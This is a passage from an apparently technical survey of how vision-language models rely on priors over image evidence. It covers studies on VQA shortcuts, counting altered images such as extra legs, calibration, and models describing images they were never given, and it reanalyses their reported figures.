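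The objects needed for rare answers are barely harder to detect than those needed for frequent ones. In *How Transferable are Reasoning Patterns in VQA?*, Kervadec, Jaunet and colleagues (2021) report that the detector found 77.1% of the needed objects for frequent answers and 75.8% for rare ones. They counted an object as found if the overlap between the detected box and the true box was at least half of their combined area. The detector therefore missed about a quarter of the needed objects in both groups, so missing the knife was an ordinary failure.

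This also helps answer a question the GQA-OOD results left open, which is whether models struggle with rare answers because they fail to see rare things or because they favour common answers. If the detector misses objects equally often in both groups, a model that falls back on the common answer will often be right in the common-answer group and wrong in the rare-answer group. However, the check covers only where the boxes are placed, and the appearance data inside a well-placed box could still be worse for rare objects.

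The oracle has no practical use because real photographs come without annotations. Kervadec, Jaunet and colleagues therefore tried to pass on what it had learned to a new model, a method they call oracle transfer. They copied the oracle's parameters into the new model, except for the first visual layers, which they initialized randomly because the new model's visual input has a different form. They then trained the new model as usual on the detector's output. In some runs, they added general pretraining on images and text before this step.

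The transferred model answered the knife question correctly. Its attention went from the word "knife" to two regions that the detector had labelled "handle", both parts of the only knife in the picture. The detector's output therefore contained evidence that the original model had failed to use. Despite the missing box, the original model's mistake was not clearly a perception error rather than a reasoning error.

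The corrected answer is weak evidence by itself, because the model would also guess "no" without seeing the picture. A better test would be to move the knife to the top of the picture and check whether the answer changes to "yes".

Across the GQA-OOD test questions, transfer helped, but not especially with rare answers. These figures use the looser definition of "rare", which is why they are well above 20%:

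| Model | Frequent answers | Rare answers |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 49.5% | 42.9% |
| with oracle transfer | 55.5% | 48.5% |
| with pretraining | 54.7% | 47.5% |
| with both | 55.2% | 48.3% |

Without pretraining, transfer added 6.0 points for frequent answers and 5.6 for rare ones. Pretraining alone did nearly as well, and adding transfer to it gained less than one point for either group. Kervadec, Jaunet and colleagues write that the gain was particularly high for rare answers and take this as a sign that the model had learned to reason, but their own figures don't support this. *Supervising the Transfer of Reasoning Patterns in VQA* (2021), a follow-up from the same year, reports that such methods still lose much of the reasoning ability when the model switches from clean to noisy input.

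### A hair dryer, a mirror and two knives

Other examples in VisQA show that mistakes that look like bias can have different causes. When asked what a woman in a photograph was holding, the transferred model answered "remote control". She was holding a hair dryer, which the detector had again missed. "Remote control" was not among the ten most common answers to that question, so the model had not simply given a common answer. Several heads linked "holding" to her hands, and some also gave weight to regions labelled "television" and "knob". When the team switched those heads off, the answer changed to "cell phone", which is more common.

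Pruning a head here means replacing its weights with equal ones, so that it averages over everything. The result suggests that the apparent television and knob had pulled the answer towards a remote control. Without them, the model moved towards answers that were more frequent overall. Pruning had a similar effect when the model was asked whether a person in a photograph was wearing shorts. The model had correctly answered "yes", although "yes" was rare for that type of question. With the four heads of one early layer pruned, it gave the common answer, "no".

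A correct answer can also be doubtful. Asked "Is this a mirror or a sofa", the model correctly said "mirror", which is the right answer to 85% of such questions in GQA. But when asked whether there was a mirror in the same image, it said "no". Jaunet and colleagues suggest that the first answer may have come from bias. However, slight evidence of a mirror is enough to choose "mirror" over "sofa", but might not be enough to choose "yes" over "no". The contradiction still shows that a model can give a correct frequent answer, which the GQA-OOD labels leave unclassified, without firmly identifying the object.

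Another photograph showed a pizza but no knife. When asked whether there were both knives and pizzas, the model answered "yes", the most frequent answer. It correctly answered "no" when asked about knives alone and when the team put "pizzas" before "knives", so it seemed to ignore whatever came before "and". Pruning 19 attention heads that focused on the word "both" corrected the answer and raised accuracy on the 34 evaluation questions containing "and" from 62% to 76%, a gain of five questions. This mistake would be classed as bias if bias were measured by counting frequent wrong answers, though the model seems to have misparsed the question.

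### What experts could tell from attention

Jaunet and colleagues also tested whether other people could use the tool to recognise bias. Six experts in deep learning, none of whom had worked on VisQA, each examined six questions with the model's answers hidden. About 75% of the time, they correctly predicted whether the model would be right, and 61% of the time they named its exact answer. Their judgments of whether it had relied on bias had a precision of 75%, compared with 50% for guessing.

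Following GQA-OOD, the team based the "true" labels on how rare the answers were, so the experts' success shows that attention patterns carry some information about the labels that rule assigns. It doesn't validate the rule. The figure also rests on only 36 judgements, from six experts answering six questions each, and the team itself says that a single example can neither confirm nor refute a hypothesis about a model.

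Researchers also dispute whether attention explains an answer at all. Jaunet and colleagues treat a link between the word "knife" and the knife in the image as necessary for a correct answer but not sufficient. Later work supports the claim that it is not sufficient. In *Seeing but Not Believing*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) used images in which people had marked the region containing the answer. In the deeper layers of several VLMs, attention was higher on the marked region than elsewhere even when the model answered wrongly. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) reports the same for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on altered pictures such as three-legged animals.

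Liu and colleagues conclude that the models had perceived the evidence and failed to use it. But a high attention weight shows only where information came from, so a model may have attended to the right region and misread it. Liu and colleagues also found that highlighting the attended regions in the image improved accuracy, so the weights do locate something useful.

Changing a model's attention gives stronger evidence of what drives its answers than looking at it. Kervadec, Jaunet and colleagues pruned whole classes of attention heads in the oracle, which scored 91.5% on GQA's validation questions. Pruning the heads that pass information from image regions to words cut accuracy to 52.8%. Pruning those that relate image regions only to one another left it at 91.4%, so a pattern in these heads would be weak evidence of why the oracle gave its answers. In the knife example, the fruit pattern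 was in a head that passes information from regions to words, the class whose pruning lowered accuracy, but without an intervention the fruit is only a possible cause of the wrong answer.

### Frequency given the objects in view

The hair dryer case points to a problem with the 33% figure as well. "Remote control" may be a rare answer to "What is the woman holding?" but a common one when there is a television in the room. Answer frequencies for a type of question are calculated without regard to what else is in the picture, but a model can learn regularities that involve both the question and the rest of the picture.

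In *Beyond Question-Based Biases*, Dancette, Cadène and colleagues (2021) searched for such regularities in VQA v2, the balanced dataset that Goyal's team built. They reduced each training example to a list of the words in the question, the objects a detector found and the correct answer, discarding word order and object positions. An algorithm then turned each combination that occurred about eight or more times into a rule. One rule predicts "tennis" whenever the question contains "what" and "sport" and the image contains a racket.

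In data mining, a rule's "confidence" is how often the rule is right. It is calculated from the data before any VQA model answers a question, so it is unrelated to a model's confidence. The tennis rule applied to 667 training examples and was right for 98% of them. It was also right for 99% of the 291 validation examples it matched. One exception was a picture with a racket and the question "What sport field is in the background?", to which the answer was soccer.

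Dancette and colleagues dropped rules with a hit rate below 0.3, so a rule could pass while being wrong more than two times in three. They chose this low threshold because, together with the minimum number of occurrences, it gave the best accuracy when all the rules voted on answers to the validation questions. If several rules had the same conditions but different answers, the team kept the one with the highest hit rate. They also removed rules that added a condition without improving the hit rate of a simpler rule for the same answer. About 1.12 million rules remained, roughly 90% of which combined words with objects.

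They then sorted those validation questions by whether the rules answered them correctly. For 63,298 questions, every matching rule gave a wrong answer, so a model that had learned only these rules would fail on all of them. These counterexamples form the core of their test, VQA-CE. For another 147,681, the "easy" questions, at least one rule was right. No rule matched the remaining 3,375.

| Model | All questions | Easy questions | Counterexamples |
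|---|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 42.3% | 61.1% | 0.0% |
| Question only | 44.1% | 58.6% | 11.6% |
| BUTD | 63.5% | 76.7% | 33.9% |
| BUTD with RUBi | 61.9% | 75.0% | 32.3% |
| BUTD with RandImg | 63.3% | 76.2% | 34.4% |
| ViLBERT | 67.8% | 80.5% | 39.2% |

BUTD and ViLBERT, a transformer pretrained on a large set of captioned images, both scored about 30 points lower on the counterexamples than overall. Seven methods for reducing bias made almost no difference. The best, RandImg, added half a point on the counterexamples, although it had raised BUTD's score on VQA-CP by almost 16 points. Methods designed to weaken the link between question and answer may not stop a model from relying on an object in the image, such as a racket.

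The 30-point drop overstates the use of shortcuts, because the counterexamples are harder in other ways. A yes-or-no question usually counts as easy, since it has only two possible answers and some rule is likely to predict the right one. Most of the counterexamples are questions that begin with "what", "where" or "why" and have many possible answers. Even a model without shortcuts would probably score lower on them.

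Results for a newer model support this reading. *FRAMES-VQA* (Huang, Maneechotesuwan and colleagues, 2025) tested PaliGemma-3B, an open model from Google. Before any training on VQA v2, the model scored 54.4% on the full validation set and 30.7% on the counterexamples, a gap of 24 points. It can't have learned the rules from VQA v2 at that stage, so either the counterexamples are harder or its earlier training contained similar regularities, which is plausible for rackets and tennis. Training on VQA v2 should have strengthened any shortcuts specific to that dataset, but the gap shrank to 15 points afterwards (86.3% against 71.7%).

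Better evidence comes from individual rules that models follow even when the rules give the wrong answer. One rule predicts "surfing" if the question contains "doing" and the image contains a man, a surfboard and a hand. It matched 55 validation examples and was wrong for seven of them. BUTD and ViLBERT answered "surfing" for all 55, while a model without the image did so for 24%. Dancette and colleagues selected the rules that best matched the models' answers from a very large number, and some of the others matched fewer than ten examples. A few perfect matches could therefore be luck, but luck is a poor explanation for a perfect match on 55 examples. The models seem to have taken a shortcut even though they used the surfboard in the image.

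### Could the fruit explain the knife?

A rule of this kind could produce the knife result without any miscalibration. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 300 training questions ask whether a utensil is in the top part of a photo, and the answer is "yes" for 100 of them. Fruit is visible in 40 of the photos, and the answer is "yes" for 38 of those, perhaps because people tend to photograph fruit in front of the cutlery. A model that recognises the fruit but can't find the utensil minimises its loss by answering "yes" to these 40 with 95% confidence. The prior odds of "yes" are 0.5. Fruit appears in 38% of the "yes" cases and 1% of the "no" cases, so seeing it multiplies the odds by 38, to 19 to 1, or 95%.

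On this account, "yes" is a rare answer to the question overall but a very common one when the photograph shows the fruit. The model would be perfectly calibrated on similar photographs, and it would use the image without locating the knife.

Neither research team tested this explanation for the knife. Jaunet and colleagues gave the frequency only for the group of similar questions, and Dancette and colleagues found their rules in VQA v2, while the knife question comes from GQA. Testing the explanation would require counting how often "yes" is right in GQA's training data when the detector reports similar objects. A regularity strong enough to multiply the odds by 39 would be unusual, so the explanation should not be assumed.

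Moving the fruit within the picture could help distinguish the two explanations. If the model had mistaken a piece of fruit for the knife, its answer should change when that fruit moves from the top to the bottom, whereas the move should make little difference if the presence of fruit had simply made its answer more likely.

Recent models make a similar mistake when an object is absent but items that usually appear with it are in view. In *SpurLens*, Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025) showed models photographs of everyday scenes and asked whether each contained a particular object that was in fact missing. Qwen3.5-9B, an open model from February 2026, wrongly answered "yes" for 6.8% of the images that contained an item that usually appears with the object and 0.3% of those that did not. For GPT-4o-mini, the rates were 11.2% and 1.4%. For each object, the team used the accompanying item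 with the largest effect, so these differences are larger than typical.

A second experiment is closer to the case of the undetected knife. Hosseini and colleagues took photographs that contained the object and deleted the parts of the model's input that covered it. Qwen2-VL still reported the object in 35% of the images with a strong companion and 15% of those without one. It reported the object 5.5% of the time when the image was completely black. The deletion leaves a gap in the shape of the object, which might be a clue, but the gap can't easily explain why the companion made such a difference.

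Most current VLMs no longer have a separate detector whose list of objects researchers can inspect. In *See, Think, Use*, Ding, Qi and colleagues (2026) instead ask the model to draw a box around every instance of the object in question. They count a wrong answer as a failure of seeing if the boxes are also wrong. They applied this method to BEAF, a set of photographs and edited copies with one object removed. Qwen3-VL-8B answered about 14% of the questions wrongly, and about 85% of those errors were failures of seeing.

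Some of the boxes lay exactly where the removed object had been. The model may have drawn these "ghost boxes" because the rest of the scene implied the object, just as it inferred an absent horse from a mounted police officer in one written explanation. A prior can influence a box as it can any other answer, and the box may not match the model's main answer. With a larger image budget, in 47% of the cases where Qwen3-VL-8B had drawn a box for the removed object, it correctly said the object was absent. When Ding and colleagues added the model's own boxes to the prompt and asked again, it said "yes" every time.

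## Extra legs and stripes: when familiar facts override the image

Counting is a sharper test of priors than asking about missing objects, because the familiar answer is one known number. *Vision Language Models are Biased* introduced the VLMBias benchmark in 2025. In it, models have to count the legs on a chicken pictured with three, or the stripes on an Adidas shoe pictured with four. Such pictures, called counterfactual images, show familiar things altered so that the usual answer is false.

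### How the VLMBias team made its images

For the animal pictures, OpenAI's o4-mini listed 100 well-known animals. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash then drew each one from the side and added a leg. The team checked every picture by hand and kept 91, showing 23 three-legged birds and 68 five-legged mammals. Image generators also altered the logos on cars and shoes. Ordinary code produced flags, chess positions and game boards with small changes, along with optical illusions and patterned grids. Each picture comes in three sizes, for a total of 1,392 images. Average accuracy varied little with size, at 15% for the smallest and 18% for the largest.

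Earlier benchmarks often put a misleading claim in the question, so either the wording or the image could have caused a wrong answer. VLMBias uses neutral wording, such as "How many legs does this animal have?" and "Count the legs of this animal". Each question has a familiar answer recorded in advance, such as "4" for a five-legged dog. The bias rate is the share of a model's answers that match these familiar answers.

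Five leading models of the time (Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7) first answered all 132 questions about unaltered images correctly. In the main test they averaged 17.05% accuracy, and 75.70% of their answers matched the familiar fact.

| Task | Images | Accuracy | Bias rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal legs | 273 | 2.1% | 94.1% |
| Logos | 207 | 6.1% | 93.0% |
| Flags | 120 | 9.3% | 88.9% |
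| Chess pieces | 144 | 26.3% | 67.9% |
| Rows and columns of game boards | 84 | 2.3% | 93.5% |
| Optical illusions | 396 | 50.9% | 49.1% |
| Patterned grids | 168 | 22.4% | 43.5% |

The illusions raise the average accuracy. They come with yes-or-no questions, half of them are unaltered, and the models did about as well as guessing. Without the illusions, average accuracy is 11.4% and the bias rate is 80.1%.

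In the grids, every cell but one follows a pattern that the team invented, so the models could not have learned it in training. Even so, 56% of the wrong answers matched what the surrounding cells implied. The expectations that override counting can therefore come from the image itself as well as from stored knowledge.

A high bias rate does not prove that a model recalled the familiar number. Many VLMBias edits change a count by one, so a model that overlooks an animal's fifth leg also answers "four". Small miscounts are common even in current models. Of the 303 counting errors that Kelly and colleagues examined, 173 were off by one or had a single wrong element.

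### Did the models have the right count?

The VLMBias team used a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a network's internal numbers, to test whether those numbers contained the leg count. They probed LLaVA-OneVision-S, a small open model that was not among the five, using 6,594 pictures of mammals with four or five legs. The probe distinguished four legs from five with 95.26% accuracy at the vision encoder's output and 89.08% at the language model's last layer. The model's own answers were right only 49.71% of the time because it answered "4" for almost every picture.

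So the model's answers did not reflect information that its encoder had extracted. The team concludes that the language model overrides the evidence with memorised knowledge, but the experiment does not fully support that. The probe, trained on 5,598 labelled examples, may have picked up traces of the editing as well as the legs themselves.

The model also struggled when no familiar fact was involved. When shown four or five plain rectangles, it gave the right number 65.5% of the time, while the probe reached 99.4%. That gap is 34 points, compared with 46 points for the legs. The prior about animals may explain the difference between the two gaps, but much of the problem seems to be getting a count from the encoder to the answer.

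The team tested the five main models on altered pictures, cutting out the backgrounds of the photographs and removing or replacing the familiar setting in the drawn images. Accuracy rose by 21.09 points to 38.14%, and the bias rate fell by 40.58 points to 35.12%. The setting clearly prompts many of the familiar answers. But correct answers replaced only about half of the familiar ones that disappeared, and answers that were neither correct nor familiar rose from 7% to 27%.

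A hint had an even more lopsided effect on o4-mini. The team showed it one labelled animal with four legs and one with five, and warned that the next animal had an unusual number. Its bias rate on the animal task fell from 97% to 13%, but its accuracy rose only from 0.2% to 8.3%, because it mostly replaced the familiar answer with another wrong number. The result resembles that of the 2020 debiasing methods, which weakened a model's prior without giving it better visual evidence. The same prompt helped GPT-4.1 much more, raising its accuracy from 9.5% to 60.8%.

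### Longer thinking, tools and size

Longer reasoning went with fewer familiar answers. For the reasoning models without tools, accuracy on a subset of the questions rose to about 40% as reasoning got longer and then fell, while the bias rate kept falling. The team calls the drop in accuracy "overthinking". However, the models determined how long they reasoned, so the longest reasoning may have occurred on the hardest images.

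The results for tools have the same limitation. With Python tools for cropping and zooming, o4-mini scored 25.1%, against 23.2% without them. It used the tools on only 29.66% of the questions and answered 51.6% of those correctly. It might not be as accurate if it were forced to use them on every question.

Larger open models were more prone to familiar answers. The bias rate was 53% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 68% for the 72B version, which was also slightly less accurate. Training a model to locate what it counts helped far more than making it larger. Moondream-2B, a small model that outputs the coordinates of each item, answered 74.4% of the animal questions correctly, compared with 2.1% for the five leading models, so the extra legs were visible enough for a small model to find.

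People could also find the alterations, given a little time. The team showed 78 participants animal pictures for 0.2 to 2 seconds. Accuracy on the altered animals rose from 50% at the shortest exposure to 94% at the longest, while the share of familiar answers fell from 34% to 5%. People also seem to rely more on what they already know when they get only a glimpse. The paper's conclusion gives a slightly different range for human accuracy, about 45% to 96%.

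### Were the models overconfident?

The paper often attributes these results to "overconfidence", but in several places its only evidence is behaviour. For example, o3 used no reasoning tokens on 36.1% of the questions, and o4-mini did not use its tools on about 70%. Neither figure measures confidence, and training that rewards quick answers to short questions could produce the same behaviour at any level of confidence.

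There is also direct evidence, for two of the models. The team ran the benchmark five times and asked for a confidence score after each answer:

| Model | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Agreement | Right at least once in five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 19.5% | 84.7% | 90.8% | 30.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 16.2% | 97.8% | 94.8% | 22.9% |

Both models are overconfident on this benchmark. Expected calibration error can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and average accuracy, so it is at least 0.65 for o4-mini and 0.82 for Claude Sonnet 3.7.

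But the team built these images to make the familiar answer wrong, so the gap is weak evidence about calibration in ordinary use. If one animal picture in a hundred were altered, and a model got 17% of the altered ones right and all of the others, its overall accuracy would be 99.2%, and a constant confidence of 98% would be slightly too low. The averages above don't show whether confidence drops when the extra leg appears. A better test would mix altered and unaltered pictures and check for that drop.

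The team also points to the stability of its results, since mean accuracy varied by less than one percentage point over the five runs. This is very weak evidence that a model repeats its answer to a particular question. A model with an independent 17% chance of being right each time it answered one of the 2,784 counting questions would also have a stable average, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 points. But it would get about 61% of the questions right at least once in five runs, far more than the 30% and 23% in the table.

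The two real models did tend to repeat their answers, though only the other columns show this. With five runs, agreement on a question is 1 if all the answers match and at most 0.8 otherwise. o4-mini's average agreement is 0.908, so it must have given the same answer all five times on at least 54% of the questions. For Claude Sonnet 3.7, the minimum is 74%.

### Would earlier answers expose the bias?

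Repeating a question can be more informative if the model sees what it answered before. Vo, Taesiri and colleagues (2025), in *B-score*, asked eight language models each question 30 times in separate conversations and 30 times within a single conversation. The B-score of an answer a is the difference between its frequencies in the two settings:

B(a) = P_separate(a) − P_single conversation(a)

When asked for a random digit in separate conversations, GPT-4o chose 7 about 70% of the time. When asked repeatedly within one conversation, it chose each digit almost equally often, so 7 came up about 10% of the time. The difference between these rates gives a B-score of about 0.6, which Vo and colleagues interpret as bias. For an easy factual question, the model gives the right answer in both settings, so the score is close to zero. Stated confidence was less useful because it hardly varied between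 the possible answers to a question.

They also used the score to decide which answers to accept. Combining it with a threshold on confidence or answer frequency improved these decisions by an average of 9.3 percentage points on their own questions.

All of the questions were text only, and the B-score might well miss a wrong answer about a shoe with a fourth stripe. If a model answers "3" in all 30 separate conversations and in every turn of the single 30-turn conversation, its B-score is zero, the same as if it had given the correct answer every time. The VLMBias results make this outcome plausible, because asking the five models to double-check their answers raised average accuracy by only 2.7 points.

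### Missing parts are harder to notice than added ones

A larger test, *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026), better separates recalled numbers from miscounts. It has 554 pairs of images covering 379 subjects, such as a rabbit with two ears and the same rabbit with four. An image generator changed the number of one part and left the rest of the picture alone. The researchers checked every pair by hand and kept most counts small, so that difficulty with large numbers would have little effect on the results.

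With reasoning switched off, 16 models averaged 91.6% accuracy on four-option multiple-choice questions about the normal images and 49.5% on the altered ones. Human accuracy was 98.9% and 97.5%, but each human answer was the majority vote of 25 people, which overstates individual accuracy. If each person were right only 70% of the time and made independent mistakes, the majority would still be right about 98% of the time.

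On the altered images, the models chose the familiar count 39.1% of the time, which accounts for 77% of their errors. If they had picked at random among the three wrong options, it would account for about 33%. When the models had to supply the number themselves, they averaged 46.8% accuracy on the altered images and gave the familiar count 39.3% of the time, so the multiple-choice format did not create the effect.

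When an edit added parts, the models gave the familiar count in 22–36% of cases, depending on how many it added. When an edit removed parts, they did so in 64–67%. The result for removed parts is the best evidence that the models were recalling the number. A model can answer "four" for a five-legged dog just by overlooking a leg, but overlooking a leg on a three-legged dog would produce "two", so a model that answers "four" has added a leg that the picture doesn't show. It might have inferred that the leg was hidden, but that inference also depends on knowing how many legs dogs have.

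Recognising the subject in the image seems to trigger the familiar number. Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference. Blurring everything except the counted parts, which makes the subject harder to recognise, raised accuracy on the altered images by an average of 4.3 points. A warning that some images were digitally altered had an effect of the same size. In four models that could reason before answering, turning reasoning on added 3.8 points.

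Alzahrani and colleagues also compared attention in right and wrong answers. Qwen3-VL-8B gave the counted parts 35% more attention when it answered correctly, and Gemma-3-4B gave them 20% more. This is compatible with the earlier finding that models attend to the right region even when they are wrong, because that region can get more attention than its surroundings but less than in correct answers. Artificially boosting attention to the counted parts raised average accuracy by 3.3 points in 14 open models, using the best of 12 settings for each model.

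The paper concludes that models have the visual evidence but underuse it, which is probably true for some of the images. But each of these interventions recovered no more than about a tenth of the 42-point drop, so most of it remains unexplained.

### Where the familiar answer wins

For images like the pirate with the eagle, Vankadaru and DuTell measured the margin, which is the model's score for the answer the image supports minus its score for the answer expected from prior knowledge. The margin equals the log-odds between the two answers, or between their first tokens if the answers are longer than one token.

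Blurring only the object that contradicted the prior lowered the average margin by 0.59 to 1.91, depending on the model, which multiplied the odds of the expected answer by roughly 1.8 to 6.8. Greying out an area of the same size elsewhere in the image had almost no effect.

Vankadaru and DuTell traced the evidence through the network by running a model on the normal image and replacing some of its internal activity with activity from a grey copy. The replacement mattered at the image positions in the early layers and at the position where the model produces its answer in the late layers. The switch came between 53% and 74% of the way through the network in all eleven models.

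A small set of attention heads then writes the evidence into the answer. In seven of the eight architectures tested, disabling 20 of these heads reversed 4–25% of the decisions that had favoured the image. Amplifying the heads, tested in nine models, was only partly effective. It corrected the answer for 12–33% of the images on which the model had followed the prior.

The evidence followed much the same path through the models when the image agreed with the prior. This counts against a special mechanism that blocks surprising images. The image probably contributes to the answer in the usual way, and the prior sometimes outweighs it. However, the margin doesn't show whether the models were calibrated, because it compares only two answers.

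### How the newest models do

Scores on VLMBias have risen since the original test. GPT-5, also from 2025, scored 30.7% on the counting questions, including 84.7% for chess pieces but only 4.8% for animal legs. *SABRE* (2026) reports 60.3% for Gemini 3.5 Flash on counting and yes-or-no questions together. The two figures aren't directly comparable, but the yes-or-no questions can't explain the whole improvement, because the five original models averaged only 25% on them.

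Other sets of altered images remain difficult. In *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026), GPT-5 answered 15.1% of the counting questions correctly and gave the familiar count on 84.5%. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest accuracy on normal images of the 16 models tested on CounterCount, at 96.9%, but got only 47.5% of the altered ones right with its reasoning switched off. Gemma-4-31B, an open model, got 64.6% of the altered images right.

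More recent models clearly use the object that contradicts common sense when it is in view. Vankadaru and DuTell tested GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon on their images of common-sense violations. The models gave the answer the image supported in 83–91% of cases when the image was cropped to that object, and in 30–51% when it was cropped to a random area of the same size.

Humanity's First Exam provides the broadest evidence on the models of late 2026, although few of its questions are about altered versions of familiar things. Kelly and colleagues wrote 136 groups of four similar questions and had each model answer every question six times. The five best models were right 96–98% of the time on a single try. The chance of answering all four questions in a group correctly on four tries each, 16 answers in total, averaged 85.8%. These questions are harder for models than everyday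 ones because the researchers kept only those that at least one earlier model had got wrong.

On this test, models seem to answer wrongly more often because they misperceive the image than because they fall back on a known fact. The study's AI judge attributed 73% of wrong answers to perception, and only 8% were answers to the familiar version of a question.

Retrying would hardly have helped the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra. It answered 97.8% of the questions correctly on one try and 97.9% at least once in four tries, so it failed nearly the same questions every time. If its errors had been scattered at random, it would have got all 16 answers right in about 70% of the groups, but the actual figure was 92.4%. More reasoning also helped little on visual questions. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased its 16-answer score by 3.1 points on these questions, compared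 with 42.4 points on mathematical and algorithmic ones.

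## Answers to questions whose image is missing

Altering an image tests whether a model notices one changed detail. A cruder test is to remove the image and compare the model's answers and confidence on the same question with and without it. If neither changes much, the model made little use of the image.

### How much confidence the image adds

In 2018, Ramakrishnan, Agrawal and Lee, in *Overcoming Language Priors in Visual Question Answering with Adversarial Regularization*, put a number on this comparison. They attached a small question-only model to a VQA model and measured how much more certain the answer became once the image was available:

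gain = H(answer | question) − H(answer | question, image)

H is entropy, the numerator in GQA-OOD's measure of uneven answers, calculated here with base-2 logarithms. Lower entropy means the model is more certain of its answer. Ramakrishnan and colleagues give the example "What color is the sky?" A model may reasonably expect "blue" before seeing the image, but it should become more certain of its answer afterward.

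Here are some invented figures for that question:

| Input | Blue | Grey | Orange | Entropy | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.88 | |
| Clear sky | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.72 |
| Overcast sky, image used | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.88 | 0 |
| Overcast sky, image ignored | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.88 | 0 |

The gain is zero in both of the last two rows, although the image reversed the answer in one and had no effect in the other. Entropy measures how concentrated the probabilities are, regardless of which answer is most likely, so one also has to compare the answers.

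Tracking a single answer avoids this problem. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) defines an image's "evidence advantage" as the log-probability of an answer with the image minus its log-probability with a blank image. If a blank image leaves the model with its question-only probabilities, the image of the overcast sky has an evidence advantage for "grey" of ln(0.80/0.15), or 1.67, when the model uses the image and zero when it doesn't.

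The clear sky gives "blue" an advantage of only ln(0.98/0.80), or 0.20, because its probability was already high. Yet the odds of "blue" rose from 4 to 1 to 49 to 1, a factor of about 12. When the prior is strong, strong visual evidence can raise confidence only slightly.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues used the gain as a training reward, alongside a penalty for questions that the question-only model could answer. A model rewarded for confidence can become more confident without using the image any better. They saw this happen when the reward could change the whole VQA model, so they let it change only the part that encodes the question. On VQA-CP, the test with changed answer frequencies, the reward alone raised BUTD's accuracy from 39.7% to 40.4%, and the reward and penalty together raised it to 41.2%. An older model, SAN, improved more with the combination, from 25.0% to 33.3%.

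Ahmed and colleagues explain why ordinary training does little to make a model use the image. The lowest average loss a model can reach without the image is H(answer | question), and the lowest with it is H(answer | question, image). The difference is the information the image adds, which is small when the question nearly settles the answer. In the earlier example with 90% red roses, the blind model's loss was 0.33, and a model that read every colour correctly could reach zero. If 99% of the roses were red, the blind model's loss would be only 0.06. Standard training data also lack questions with a missing or wrong image, so the loss never penalizes a model for answering them.

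### Descriptions of pictures nobody sent

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested how leading models of late 2025 respond to questions about images they were never given. Their test, Phantom-0, has 200 such questions in 20 categories. One is "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and several variants described visual details in over 60% of cases on average. The team calls such a description a mirage. The rate rose to 90–100% for most models when the prompt also told them to base their statements on the visual evidence, as evaluation prompts often do.

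The descriptions were often very specific. Gemini-3-Pro gave a Texas licence plate as "BYR 3342" and counted 98 people in a crowd. When asked to identify the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle.

Asadi and colleagues call these answers confident, but they didn't measure any of the three kinds of confidence defined earlier. They had GPT-5 judge whether each response mentioned a missing image or expressed doubt, and counted the response as a mirage if it did neither. An answer can express no doubt and still have a low probability.

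In their medical experiment, they asked Gemini-3-Pro to describe and diagnose a non-existent image 200 times for each of five image types (brain scans, chest X-rays, heart traces, pathology slides and skin moles). The diagnoses varied from run to run, so agreement was clearly below 1. This suggests that repeated sampling would have revealed uncertainty that the wording of a single reply hid.

The diagnoses also leaned towards disease. "Normal" and no diagnosis at all were among the most common results, but the various diseases together outnumbered them. Heart attacks, melanoma and carcinoma came up often. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that a model fills in the image its training makes most likely for the question, and that images tend to enter training data because they show something noteworthy. If so, the bias would come from how often images of disease appear in the training data, though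 neither team counted them. The prompt probably contributed too. It asked for a "final diagnosis" of "my" scan, in words a worried patient might use, and falsely stated that one image was attached.

The models detected a missing image more often in their consumer apps than through the programming interfaces used for the main tests. Falsely mentioning an attachment in the prompt removed most of that difference. If an upload fails in software that automatically adds "one attachment" to the prompt, the model could therefore return a diagnosis instead of an error message.

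### How much accuracy survives without images

Asadi and colleagues also ran four models on six established benchmarks with the images removed. They define the mirage score as accuracy without images divided by accuracy with them. The models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average, and the averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%.

Chance explains part of this. A model that guesses among five options is right 20% of the time, so if it scores 60% with images, guessing alone gives it a mirage score of 33%. On yes-or-no questions, a model that scores 75% with images would keep 67% of that accuracy by guessing. One of the six benchmarks, the radiology test VQA-RAD, consists entirely of yes-or-no questions in the version the team used.

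For three of the benchmarks, the paper gives enough figures to correct for chance. MicroVQA covers microscopy and MedXpertQA-MM covers medicine, both with five options per question. MMMU-Pro covers academic subjects and has four options. The last column subtracts the guessing rate from both accuracies before dividing them:

| Model and benchmark | Without images | With images | Mirage score | From guessing alone | Corrected for chance |
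|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, MicroVQA | 43.8% | 61.5% | 71% | 33% | 57% |
| GPT-5.1, MedXpertQA-MM | 43.9% | 65.5% | 67% | 31% | 52% |
| GPT-5.1, MMMU-Pro | 47.9% | 76.0% | 63% | 33% | 45% |
| Gemini-3-Pro, MicroVQA | 32.1% | 68.8% | 47% | 29% | 25% |
| Gemini-3-Pro, MedXpertQA-MM | 37.9% | 77.8% | 49% | 26% | 31% |
| Gemini-3-Pro, MMMU-Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 55% | 31% | 35% |

After the correction, the models keep between a quarter and just over half of their accuracy when images are removed. That is still a lot for tests of visual understanding, but much less than 70–80%. The figures also contradict the paper's claim that, for every model on every benchmark, accuracy without images exceeded the gain from adding them. Gemini-3-Pro scored 32.1% on MicroVQA without images and gained 36.7 points with them. On MedXpertQA-MM, it scored 37.9% without images and gained 39.9 points.

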